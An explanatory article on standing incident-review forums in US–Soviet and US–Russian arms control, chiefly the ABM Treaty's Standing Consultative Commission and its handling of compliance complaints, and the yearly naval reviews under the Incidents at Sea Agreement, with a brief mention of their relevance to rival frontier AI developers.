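# Standing incident-review forums in arms control and among AI developers

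## What is a standing incident-review forum?

A standing incident-review forum, or standing review forum for short, is a body or meeting that parties set up in advance by agreement to raise complaints and incidents on a regular schedule. The best-known examples come from military agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. The two sides were rivals and expected to remain so, and they wanted a place to argue about an agreement without putting the agreement itself at risk.

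Part of the trouble is that no drafter can foresee every case. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy) limited the two governments' anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the interceptors, launchers and radars used to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Its limits extend to any radar "of a type tested in an ABM mode", but none of its sixteen articles defines that phrase. Readers could therefore disagree about whether an ordinary air-defence radar counts if it happens to be running while a missile flies past.

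Each side also sees the other's conduct imperfectly. Under the 1972 treaty, both relied on national technical means (their own satellites, radars and other sensors). A satellite photograph of a building does not show what the building is for. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) notes that each government analyses such data alone and that the evidence can stay unclear even after careful work, so a finding of violation is almost always a matter of judgment. Sailors had a similar problem at closer range. In the late 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, American and Soviet ships bumped one another and aircraft made threatening movements. The crew of a ship that was bumped could not know whether the other captain had misjudged a turn or was following orders.

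An unexplained event of this kind can look like cheating, and without a forum, the party that notices it has poor options. It can ignore the event and remain suspicious, or protest in public, which puts the other government on the defensive before anyone has established the facts. It can also retaliate, perhaps against something that was never a violation, or reopen the agreement, at the risk that both sides then try to renegotiate every other clause they have come to regret. These responses are out of proportion to the usual case. Podvig and Woolf report that most of the questions that came before the US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions were fairly technical, and that an explanation or an adjusted procedure could settle them.

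The two governments therefore wrote a Standing Consultative Commission into the 1972 treaty. Article XIII had it consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". An ambiguous situation is conduct that may or may not break an agreement and needs explanation. Because the commission could consider such situations, a delegation could ask about a radar without first accusing anyone of a breach.

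### Hotlines, inspections, databases and courts

Review forums are easily confused with other arrangements for accidents and violations, such as hotlines and notification centres. A hotline is a permanent direct line between named offices for urgent messages, such as the one Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. A notification centre is a staffed office that sends and receives agreed messages, routine and urgent, around the clock. Both move information quickly, whereas a forum may meet months after the event, with experts in the room and time to disagree. Because the forum's date is fixed, a party can raise a minor matter there without the alarm that an urgent message would cause.

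Delegates to a forum argue over what the facts mean, and they can do so without inspectors to gather facts on the other side's territory. The 1972 treaty provided for no inspectors. Inspections ended in May 2001 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which from 1988 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty's commission still held a formal meeting about a suspect Russian missile in late 2016, according to Podvig and Woolf.

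An incident database stores reports of accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) for others to study, and nobody named in an entry has to reply. In a forum, the party that must explain itself meets the others face to face, often in private. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text, the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in 1998, keeps details of the talks between the parties "to foster a free exchange of views" and allows outsiders to see only a summary that both have approved. The drawback of this privacy is that outsiders learn little from the discussions.

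Unlike a court, the Standing Consultative Commission could not rule against a party that disagreed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American policy group, notes that it also could not impose sanctions. Podvig and Woolf contrast the US–Soviet treaties with many multilateral conventions, whose members created an independent organisation to collect data and adjudicate disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union kept those powers for themselves, so a question stayed open until both agreed to close it.

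### The path of a complaint

Suppose two states, A and B, have a treaty similar to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allows each state to test missile defences at certain test ranges but forbids both from using ordinary air-defence radars for missile defence. A's sensors detect one of B's air-defence radars transmitting at a test range the same day B fires an interceptor there.

Before anything goes to B, A's analysts work out what they are looking at, and officials decide whether to raise it. Officials can raise it without having concluded that B broke the treaty. Doing so still has drawbacks, because B can learn something about what A's sensors detect from a precise question, and a vague one is hard to answer. Politics also affects the decision. A government that values the treaty may let a doubtful case go, while one that wants to pressure the other side may pursue a breach of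 little military importance. Podvig and Woolf find examples of both in the American record.

If A goes ahead, its delegation presents the matter privately at a session of the forum, giving the place, the date and the treaty article at issue. At this stage the delegates need a shared account of the facts more than agreement about blame. In the 1980s dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, the two governments at least understood what they were arguing about, and Podvig and Woolf think this helped. They contrast it with the dispute that ended the INF Treaty in 2019, in which the United States went years without formally telling Russia which missile it meant.

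B's delegates may well have no answer ready. They take the question home, ask the air-defence command what its crew was doing, and return with an explanation, perhaps at the next session. B decides how much to disclose, since under Article XIII of the 1972 treaty the parties supplied information "on a voluntary basis". Suppose B replies that the radar was watching for stray aircraft to keep the range safe.

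If A finds this convincing, the matter ends. If not, B may still switch the radar off during later tests, without admitting anything. Or the delegates may discover that they read the treaty differently and write down a common reading. This is an implementing understanding, an agreement made inside the forum on how to apply an existing obligation without amending it. If none of this happens, B repeats its denial, A repeats its complaint, and the forum reaches deadlock. A can keep raising the matter, pass it up to ministers or heads of government or, in the extreme, withdraw from the treaty.

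In other cases, the party responsible for an incident reports it to the forum. An agreement that requires such reports needs a notification threshold, which is the level of seriousness at which one party must tell the other about an incident.

The Standing Consultative Commission rarely deadlocked, according to a commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. In that account, every American complaint was resolved because either the Soviet activity stopped or further information removed the concern. The Krasnoyarsk radar fits that description only loosely. American delegates raised it in 1983, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not agree to dismantle it until September 1989, in a letter to President George H. W. Bush.

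### Clarifying an agreement and amending it

Parties to a treaty can amend it, which changes their obligations, or reach an implementing understanding on how to carry out the obligations they already have. The distinction has large practical consequences because an amendment may need ratification, the formal act by which a state binds itself to a treaty. In the United States, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting before ratifying.

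Article XIV of the 1972 treaty put amendments through the same procedure as the treaty itself. The treaty was signed on 26 May 1972, the Senate consented on 3 August, President Nixon ratified it on 30 September, and it entered into force on 3 October, a little over four months after signature. In July 1974 the two governments decided to cut the number of areas that each could defend from two to one. This took away a right that both had held, so they wrote a protocol with its own ratification clause. They also allowed each side to move its defences once to the other permitted area, and left the procedure for giving notice of the move to the commission, whose delegates worked it out.

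The delegates also took up the phrase "tested in an ABM mode", which the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* defines. An ABM radar qualifies if, for instance, it has tracked a strategic missile in flight and guided an interceptor toward it, whether or not the interceptor hit. Other radars do not qualify merely because a missile crossed their field of view during normal operation. To address A's worry about B, the parties agreed not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same time when both are at the same test range, so as to avoid ambiguous situations. The statement contains no ratification clause. It refers future doubts about individual radars back to the commission, so its drafters did not have to foresee every case.

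Much of a commission's output is more modest than this. Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, delegations to the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012) agreed in a one-sentence decision on 7 February 2012 to exchange flight data from one missile launch each. The parties also authorized the commission to make technical changes to the treaty's Protocol that did not affect substantive rights or obligations. This is a middle course, since the treaty text changes, but through a lighter procedure that the parties accepted beforehand.

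It can be hard to tell whether a forum is clarifying a treaty or amending it. In 2007 Russia flight-tested the RS-24, which was in effect an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) prohibited adding warheads to existing types, and Podvig and Woolf write that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation. The United States apparently chose not to pursue it. In START's commission the two sides agreed that distinctive paint on the launcher and a red box on the missile's container would mark the RS-24 as a new type. This kept to the letter of the treaty and avoided a dispute, but it also relaxed, in substance, a limit that legislators had approved, and critics of such forums could fairly object to that.

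Legislators sometimes intervene, and they may insist on treating a clarification like a treaty if it is important enough. In September 1997 the members of the Standing Consultative Commission signed agreements on how to tell ABM systems from defences against shorter-range missiles. The announcement of the signing, published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, gives the purpose as "clarifying the line" between the two. Yet according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament refused in 2000 to let START II, a further treaty on nuclear reductions, enter into force until the United States had ratified the 1997 agreements.

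### Two families of forum

A consultative commission is a standing review forum that states set up in an arms-control treaty to handle compliance and implementation. In the Standing Consultative Commission, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. One commission can serve more than one agreement. The two governments also used this one for questions about their 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, under Article VI of that agreement (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

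The other family consists of professional reviews between armed services. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed in 1972. The agreement sets rules for safe conduct but does not limit weapons. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the navies meet every year to review how the agreement is working. When they met in Moscow in May 2021, their subjects included intercepts of aircraft in international airspace and encounters between ships over the previous year, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

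The 1998 US–China agreement, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, belongs to this second type. An admiral or general heads each delegation to its annual meeting, which normally lasts two or three days. The agreement took effect on signature. Either side can end it with three months' notice, whereas a party leaving the 1972 ABM Treaty had to give six months' notice and name the extraordinary events that had endangered its supreme interests.

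A complaint is probably less serious in a professional review than in a commission, where the suspicion is that a state has cheated on a treaty. A near collision raised in a professional review may be one officer's mistake, which his superiors can correct without conceding anything about national policy.

A commission also depends on its treaty. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after the American withdrawal that NTI, a US nuclear-security organisation, describes. New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, by the NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026), and had a ten-year term that the parties could extend by five years at most, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains. It could not run past February 2026. The main forums, by the year in which the parties signed the underlying agreement, are these:

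- **1972:** the yearly review under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, between the US and Soviet (later Russian) navies.
- **1972:** the Standing Consultative Commission, for the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement.
- **1987:** the Special Verification Commission, for the INF Treaty.
- **1991:** the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, for START.
- **1998:** the talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, between the US and Chinese defence ministries.
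- **2010:** the Bilateral Consultative Commission, for New START.

AI incidents have revived interest in these bodies because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are rivals too. When one company's system causes or nearly causes harm, the others and their governments may be unable to tell an accident from recklessness. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents, which raises the question of what regular review, if any, should go with it.

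## How did the Standing Consultative Commission settle treaty complaints?

According to a paper in the Ford Library, American negotiators proposed a standing forum in the second week of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. They expected compliance questions to come up under any agreement this complex. The Soviet side agreed, and both governments included an article on the subject in their early treaty drafts.

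That article became Article XIII of the ABM Treaty. Besides discussing compliance and ambiguous situations and supplying information voluntarily, the two parties were to use the commission to:

- consider unintended interference with national technical means;
- consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty;
- agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems;
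- consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

On 21 December 1972 the parties signed a memorandum that formally created the commission. The memorandum made it responsible for a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, in addition to the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement.

### Rules and privacy

The memorandum required at least two sessions a year in Geneva, and either side's commissioner could call an extra one on reasonable notice. The sessions listed in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) lasted from just over two weeks to eleven weeks. Between sessions, the commissioners could write to each other through diplomatic channels.

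Each commissioner had a deputy and whatever staff his government wanted. The US president appointed the American commissioner and deputy, and their advisers included a senior intelligence officer who monitored what the delegation revealed. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had worked on foreign missiles at the CIA. His Soviet counterpart was a general, G. I. Ustinov. According to Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, Soviet delegates worked from written directives and could not discuss anything outside them. Everard therefore thought the commission served the Soviet side more as a channel for messages than as a place to negotiate.

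On 30 May 1973 the two commissioners approved nine short regulations, under which they took turns presiding. They were to tell each other in advance, "when possible", what they meant to raise, but either could raise any relevant matter without notice. They could also set up working groups and, if necessary, sign a joint record of a discussion in both languages.

Under the eighth regulation, the commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only with the express consent of both commissioners. Graybeal defended this rule before the Senate, arguing that it let delegates clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. He added that American negotiators had made clear in 1973 that no commissioner could veto a US government decision to publish. The US government published a paper on compliance in February 1978, and Soviet delegates objected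 the following month. They had already complained about American press articles speculating about Soviet violations before a session in early 1975. The American delegates answered that the public needed some information about compliance, and the Soviet side did not formally raise the subject again.

Because of this rule, outsiders know the commission's early work largely through the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). It contains the declassified transcript of a secret hearing, with many deletions, and reprints a July 1979 State Department report on each complaint. The administration was then asking the Senate to approve SALT II, a further treaty on offensive arms, so it had strong reason to present the record favorably. Graybeal had retired by then and testified only for himself, but he was also describing his own work.

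### How Washington prepared a complaint

A complaint began with an intelligence finding, for example that Soviet crews were digging silos of an unfamiliar shape. Intelligence agencies reported what they saw and how sure they were, and policy officials decided whether it was a violation.

By 1979, a finding went first to an intelligence steering group on monitoring and then to an interagency working group under the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy. The working group compared the evidence with the wording of the agreement and made a recommendation, which the heads of the departments also considered if necessary. The president then decided whether to raise the matter. After delegates raised it in Geneva, the same groups prepared their instructions for each further step. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as commissioner, told senators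 that neither he nor his staff chose what to raise.

Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether officials followed any guidelines. Buchheim offered only what he called common sense. A question should not expose intelligence sources, waste intelligence resources or annoy everyone with a triviality, and it had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement. Beyond that, he thought officials did and should decide case by case. Graybeal stressed getting the facts right first and acknowledged that the United States had delayed one complaint about an air-defence radar for what he considered good reasons.

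Senator John Glenn worried that an administration that had just spent months persuading the country to accept a treaty would be reluctant to announce violations of it, and that subordinates might weaken a complaint before the president saw it. Graybeal replied that officials who believed in arms control had the most to lose from leaving a suspicion unresolved. Both incentives are plausible, and Congress had no good way to tell which prevailed. Six committees received any understandings that the delegates reached in Geneva, and the intelligence committees could also see monitoring reports. But none of these committees received the minutes of the working group, where officials discussed which suspicions to pursue or drop.

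### What the United States complained about

Graybeal listed eight American complaints from the 1970s. He said the commission first discussed compliance at a special session that the United States requested in early 1975. This was probably the short session that began on 28 January.

One of the eight concerned unexplained silos. Article I of the Interim Agreement banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973, American analysts found silos of a new design under construction at several Soviet missile sites. Silos built to hold missiles would have violated the agreement, but Soviet officials replied that these were hardened control posts from which crews would launch the missiles in other silos. The delegates discussed the matter through 1975 and 1976 while American agencies gathered more intelligence, and in early 1977 Washington accepted the explanation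 and closed the case.

Senator Gordon Humphrey later attacked this outcome. He argued that the first such silos had appeared in 1970, so the government had taken seven years just to accept the Soviet position. Everard replies that the United States had noticed the early silos by 1972 but mistook them for ordinary missile silos, and that it queried the additional ones in June 1973, within months of spotting them. If Graybeal's dating is right, that first query presumably went through some channel other than the commission. Everard's argument is stronger on the substance, since control posts were legal and American intelligence eventually supported the Soviet account. Still, nearly four years was a long time for the United States to be unsure whether the Soviet Union was building missile launchers.

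The air-defence radar case took less time. Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode". During 1973 and 1974, American sensors picked up signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking strategic missiles as they came down toward a test range. The crews might have been making permitted measurements of the missiles' flight or collecting data for a missile defence, which the treaty barred. Soviet delegates pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or measurement. They denied any test in an ABM mode, and the activity stopped shortly afterwards.

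The Soviet reply drew on an April 1972 statement in which the US delegation gave its reading of the phrase and exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. Buchheim told the senators that Soviet officials studied such statements and described their own conduct in terms that matched them, without citing them. The exemption had given them a ready defence. The delegates later closed part of this gap with the agreed definition of ABM testing and the ban on simultaneous tests described earlier.

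A third complaint was about concealment, because both 1972 agreements prohibited deliberate measures that impeded verification by national technical means. Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programmes grew substantially during 1974. It had not yet prevented the United States from checking compliance, but US officials worried about where the trend would lead and told the Soviet side so. In early 1975 they concluded that concealment was no longer expanding, though they did not claim that it had ended.

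The subject came up again in early 1977, when American analysts saw a large net over a missile silo that Soviet crews were converting at a test range. The Interim Agreement limited increases in the size of silos, and a net could hide such an increase. The United States first raised the issue in the SALT II negotiations, where the two sides were already discussing concealment. Soviet officials maintained that the agreement did not apply to the silo, but then removed the net.

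Delegates could do much less about the SS-19, a new Soviet missile. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of talks the American delegation announced its own definition, based on volume, which the Soviet delegation rejected. The SS-19 was considerably larger than the missile it replaced, but when the United States raised this in early 1975, it could say only that the missile was inconsistent with an American statement. The commission soon left the matter to the SALT II negotiators, who adopted a definition that classed the SS-19 as light. Because the United States was "likely to buy the same horse twice", Graybeal saw no sense in pursuing the same limit in both the commission and the SALT II talks.

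Buchheim, too, assured the committee that every American complaint had been resolved. The SS-19 complaint is hard to describe as resolved, because Soviet forces kept the missile and the United States dropped its definition. American delegates were asking the commission for a limit that their negotiators had failed to obtain in 1972, and nothing in the agreement supported their request.

### The launchers the Soviet Union dismantled late

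The clearest Soviet breach in this record involved the rules for replacing old missile launchers. Under the Interim Agreement and its protocol, the Soviet Union could have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but for each one beyond the 740th it had to dismantle or destroy an older launcher. The agreement did not define dismantling or set a deadline, and the parties were to work out procedures covering both.

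Writing those procedures was the commission's first major job. The delegates finished in June 1974, and the two foreign ministers, Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, signed the result in Moscow on 3 July. The delegates had agreed that restoring an old launcher should take longer than building a new one, and they listed the physical steps that would bring a site to that condition. When a new submarine left port for its sea trials, a four-month clock started for the old launchers it replaced. The American delegates, whose country was not retiring missile launchers, asked for strict terms and got about 80 per cent of what they wanted, by Graybeal's estimate.

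In August 1975 the Soviet Union passed 740 launchers. It had already begun dismantling 34 old ones, so it was still complying with the rules. Each side reported on its dismantling on the first day of every session. American analysts expected the next Soviet report to show six launchers over 740, but it showed 23, which meant the Soviet Union had a larger obligation to dismantle old launchers than Washington had known about. The analysts rechecked their own evidence and concluded that the Soviet figure was correct.

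By early 1976 the Soviet Union had 51 old launchers to dismantle, and American officials could see that it would miss the deadline for many of them. They decided to raise this in the commission, but before they could, the Soviet side admitted that 41 launchers were late, citing technical reasons. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official at the hearing, thought the admission was difficult for the Soviet Union and that only its highest leaders could have approved it.

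The two sides then agreed on a remedy. The Soviet Union said it would finish the work by 1 June 1976. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was done, so any further delay would hold up its own new submarines. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union met both conditions.

In September 1979, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote, citing intelligence documents, that the Soviet assurance in June was a lie and that crews had not finished until October. Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, read the column aloud at the hearing and asked for a response, but the government deleted parts of the answers before releasing the transcript. The State Department acknowledged minor procedural discrepancies at some of the sites after June 1976, but insisted that none of the launchers could fire a missile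 or return to service quickly. The sites may have been useless for launching well before crews had completed every step on the list, but the published record does not settle the matter.

The witnesses also differed over what the Soviet Union had violated. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, the only violation he knew of. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed, so it had not broken the agreement itself. Muskie doubted that the procedures could be separated from the agreement, because they defined what it required. McCrory said that was a question for lawyers, and Graybeal answered that the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement.

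Because the text gave a date and a list of steps, both governments knew that the work was late, and the delegates had less to argue about and could spend their time on the remedy. But the same precision turned a delay of little military importance into a formal breach that anyone could cite to accuse Moscow of cheating. The United States also had to keep checking, and Graybeal complained that intelligence agencies were wasting effort on the last details of launch sites that crews had almost completely dismantled.

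### What the Soviet Union complained about

Soviet delegates brought complaints too, and Buchheim said they insisted on roughly equal numbers. He told the committee that if Soviet activities took up too much of the discussion, the Soviet delegates would find something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal believed that only one Soviet complaint in his time reflected a real and legitimate concern.

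That complaint concerned shelters over the silos of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. Crews had long used small covers to keep out the weather while they worked. In 1973 they changed to prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The shelters blocked the view from Soviet satellites, and Soviet delegates called this deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather.

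In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half and said it had been in compliance all along. The Soviet side said the smaller shelters still interfered with verification. In November 1978 its negotiators raised the matter again in the SALT II talks, saying the shelters made it even harder to distinguish silos for Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, from silos for Minuteman III, which carried several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on such covers into the SALT II Treaty. As the Soviet Union had done with its net, the United States denied that the rule applied to its shelters and then removed them.

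In 1975 the Soviet delegates asked about a large radar that the United States was building on Shemya Island, in Alaska's Aleutian chain. The ABM Treaty allowed ABM radars only in certain areas, which did not include Shemya. The American delegates answered that the radar was for early warning, for tracking objects in space and for monitoring Soviet missiles as part of American national technical means. The State Department believed that this answer had removed the concern, but cited no Soviet statement to that effect. In October 1978 the Soviet delegates raised a broader concern. They feared that two more large radars the United States had begun building, in Massachusetts and California, could combine with the existing ones to support a defence of the whole country, which the treaty forbade. The American delegates supplied technical information, much of it already public, to show that the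 new radars were for early warning. The Soviet side "took note", which did not mean that it agreed.

Another Soviet complaint looked to Graybeal like an attempt to balance the American ones. The Soviet delegates asked about the 177 launchers for the Atlas and Titan I, obsolete American missiles out of service since 1966. The United States had sold some of the sites, and Church mentioned one in his home state, Idaho, that was now used to store pesticides. Graybeal's delegation described the condition of the launchers, and American officials took photographs. The commission's discussion ended in mid-1975, and the SALT II negotiators later exempted all 177 launchers.

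Buchheim was more sympathetic. He pointed out that some of these launchers were still substantially intact, and that the United States had never dismantled them as thoroughly as it required the Soviet Union to dismantle its own. Americans saw nothing wrong with that "because we are the good guys". In his experience, the Soviet government cared a great deal that an agreement should look balanced as well as be balanced. This helps explain the demand for equal numbers of complaints, though that demand also meant delegates spent time on questions that worried nobody much.

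Photographs also helped in a smaller case. The United States had abandoned a half-built ABM site at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and Soviet delegates thought crews had skipped a detail of the dismantling procedures. The American delegates showed them pictures of the site before and after dismantling, which apparently satisfied them. The voluntary information clause allowed a government to offer such pictures but not to demand them.

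### Implementing understandings

Buchheim said complaints took up only a small fraction of the discussion in Geneva. The delegates spent most of their time on how to carry out the agreements. In 1974, they wrote procedures for dismantling ABM equipment alongside the rules for old missile launchers. A 1976 protocol covered the replacement of ABM equipment and the procedure for moving a defended area. They also agreed on a faster way to send the urgent messages required by the 1971 agreement on the risk of nuclear war.

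Some complaints led to new understandings. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, where its long-range test missiles came down. The treaty allowed test-range ABM radars only at "current or additionally agreed" ranges, but it did not list them. In 1972 the American negotiators had offered a list that omitted Kamchatka, and the Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected it. Soviet delegates now said that a range with radars had existed there when the treaty was signed, and an older ABM radar at the site gave this claim some support. The Americans accepted Kamchatka as a test range. In return, the Soviet Union acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were its only two ABM test ranges, and the two sides reached an understanding on how either could establish another.

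According to the State Department, the new radar had no strategic significance, and the United States raised it to set the record straight. The United States questioned a Soviet notice about surplus ABM test launchers for a similar reason. The Soviet Union had taken these launchers out of use in 1972, before the detailed procedures existed, and later reported that it had dismantled them in full accordance with those procedures. American intelligence indicated that several did not quite meet the standard. The United States wanted more careful reports in future, when an error might matter.

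The Senate did not vote on the 1974 procedures. Graybeal explained that they "posed no new obligation in terms of limits", so the administration sent them to the relevant committees for information only. The texts stayed secret at Soviet request. Graybeal's distinction between carrying out existing limits and adding new ones worked well enough for the steps in dismantling a launcher, but was much harder to apply once delegates had to decide which weapons the ABM Treaty covered.

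### The 1997 agreements

The commission survived attacks on it in the 1980s, the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute and the collapse of the Soviet Union. According to the Acronym Institute, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part alongside Russia and the United States from 1993. The five delegations had to settle who had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the treaty and how to treat theatre missile defences, which protect troops or a region against shorter-range missiles.

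The ABM Treaty did not directly limit theatre defences, but Article VI forbade the parties to give any non-ABM system the capability to counter strategic missiles. It did not specify what level of capability would violate this rule. An interceptor fast enough to stop an advanced theatre missile might also have some chance against a strategic one.

Delegates took nearly four years to agree on where to draw the line. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers the slower systems, whose interceptors fly at no more than 3 kilometres per second, according to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*. Delegates had concluded that text in 1996. Faster interceptors were harder to agree on, and Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set the main terms themselves at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. They ruled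 out space-based interceptors for theatre defence and promised to exchange detailed information on their plans every year, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). They referred later questions about theatre defences to the commission. On 21 August, the delegates completed the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), which was based on these terms.

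Representatives of the five states signed both statements on 26 September, along with an agreement on confidence-building measures and new regulations for a five-state commission. A separate memorandum made the four former Soviet republics joint successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty.

Formally, the two statements clarified an existing obligation, as the 1974 procedures had. But the governments were now deciding which new defences they could build, and the memorandum changed the parties to the treaty. By Graybeal's test, these changes were much closer to an amendment, and the governments treated them like one. Cerniello reported at the time that all five states had to approve the texts before they could enter into force. The Clinton administration intended to send the demarcation agreements and the memorandum to the Senate, where observers expected a hard fight.

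The administration planned to do this only after the Russian parliament approved START II. Parliament did so in 2000, with the demand for American ratification described earlier. The delegates in Geneva had finished their work and could do nothing about the remaining decisions, which belonged to legislators.

The agreements had not taken effect when the American withdrawal ended the ABM Treaty in June 2002. The treaty's withdrawal clause did not require a party to take its reasons to the commission before withdrawing.

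## How do two navies review incidents at sea each year?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement set up a yearly naval review that continued for almost two decades after the Standing Consultative Commission ended. The agreement was a response to dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. These encounters had killed people since the start of the Cold War, with most of the early deaths occurring in the air.

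In the early years of the Cold War, American aircraft gathering intelligence flew along the Soviet border and sometimes crossed it, and Soviet forces attacked them. These clashes killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators between 1945 and 1960, according to the naval historian David Winkler (quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). The Soviet navy stayed close to home in those years, but by the 1960s it was operating around the world. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) describes how dangerous encounters shifted from the air to the sea.

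Crews staged mock attacks, and some of the bumping and low flying of the late 1960s ended badly. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the destroyer was trying to stop them from disrupting flights from an American aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of another carrier, the USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting one more, killing the whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) treats these incidents as the background to the 1972 agreement.

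The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. By then the danger had grown. More than 200 Soviet vessels took part in a 1970 exercise called Okean, and Redden and Saunders think such crowding changed how both governments saw the risk. In an air clash, ground controllers directed the pilots, which helped to keep it small, but a collision in a busy stretch of sea could draw in other ships before anyone ashore could intervene. During the talks, a Soviet interpreter said privately that his country's naval leaders worried that some of their young captains lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for command.

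The Soviet Union also had more to lose from harassment than before, because its own intelligence ships now worked near American coasts and fleets. Relations between the two governments were improving too. Redden and Saunders say the evidence is too thin to weigh these motives exactly, though they believe fear of escalation mattered most.

Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the talks moved quickly because they were practical and the negotiators kept them out of politics. The main disagreement was over whether to specify how close ships and aircraft could come to one another, as the Soviet side wanted, or to set only general rules of good conduct, as the American side wanted. Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Soviet negotiators gave way on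 the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. Without a fixed distance, violations were much harder to establish, and officers had to argue over whether a particular pass had been dangerous.

### Rules and signals

Under the agreement, ships operating near each other must stay well clear to avoid a collision. They may not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations or obstruct ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, nor may they launch objects toward them or light up their bridges. Pilots must approach ships with caution and may not perform aerobatics over them.

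Each navy may still spy on the other. A surveillance ship only has to keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it is watching, in the words the Federation of American Scientists quotes. Both navies depended on surveillance, so a ban would probably have ended the talks.

According to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a standing instruction to American commanders, the agreement applies only beyond territorial waters and covers submarines only when surfaced. By 2008 the list of forbidden acts also included using lasers in ways that injure people or damage equipment, and deliberately interfering with communications.

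A captain who sees a warship turn toward him needs to know what it is about to do, so in 1974 the two navies adopted a table of special signals to supplement the international code that all ships use. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples such as "UY2", which means that the sender is preparing to conduct missile exercises, and "ZL3", which means that the sender has received a signal but not understood it. Crews can send these signals by flag, flashing light or radio, starting with a prefix that identifies the shared table. Where safety requires it, they can speak English over the radio.

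Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as firing missiles into an area of open sea.

### From the ship to the review table

The 2008 instruction also describes the American half of the review process step by step. If a Russian jet flies dangerously low over an American destroyer, for example, the crew promptly sends a message up the chain of command with the position, course and speed of both sides, the distance between them and any signals they exchanged. The crew must not delay this message to collect better evidence, because the head of the navy may want to raise the matter soon with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. Under the instruction, that conversation is not a diplomatic protest and officers should not call it one, since the government makes protests through diplomats.

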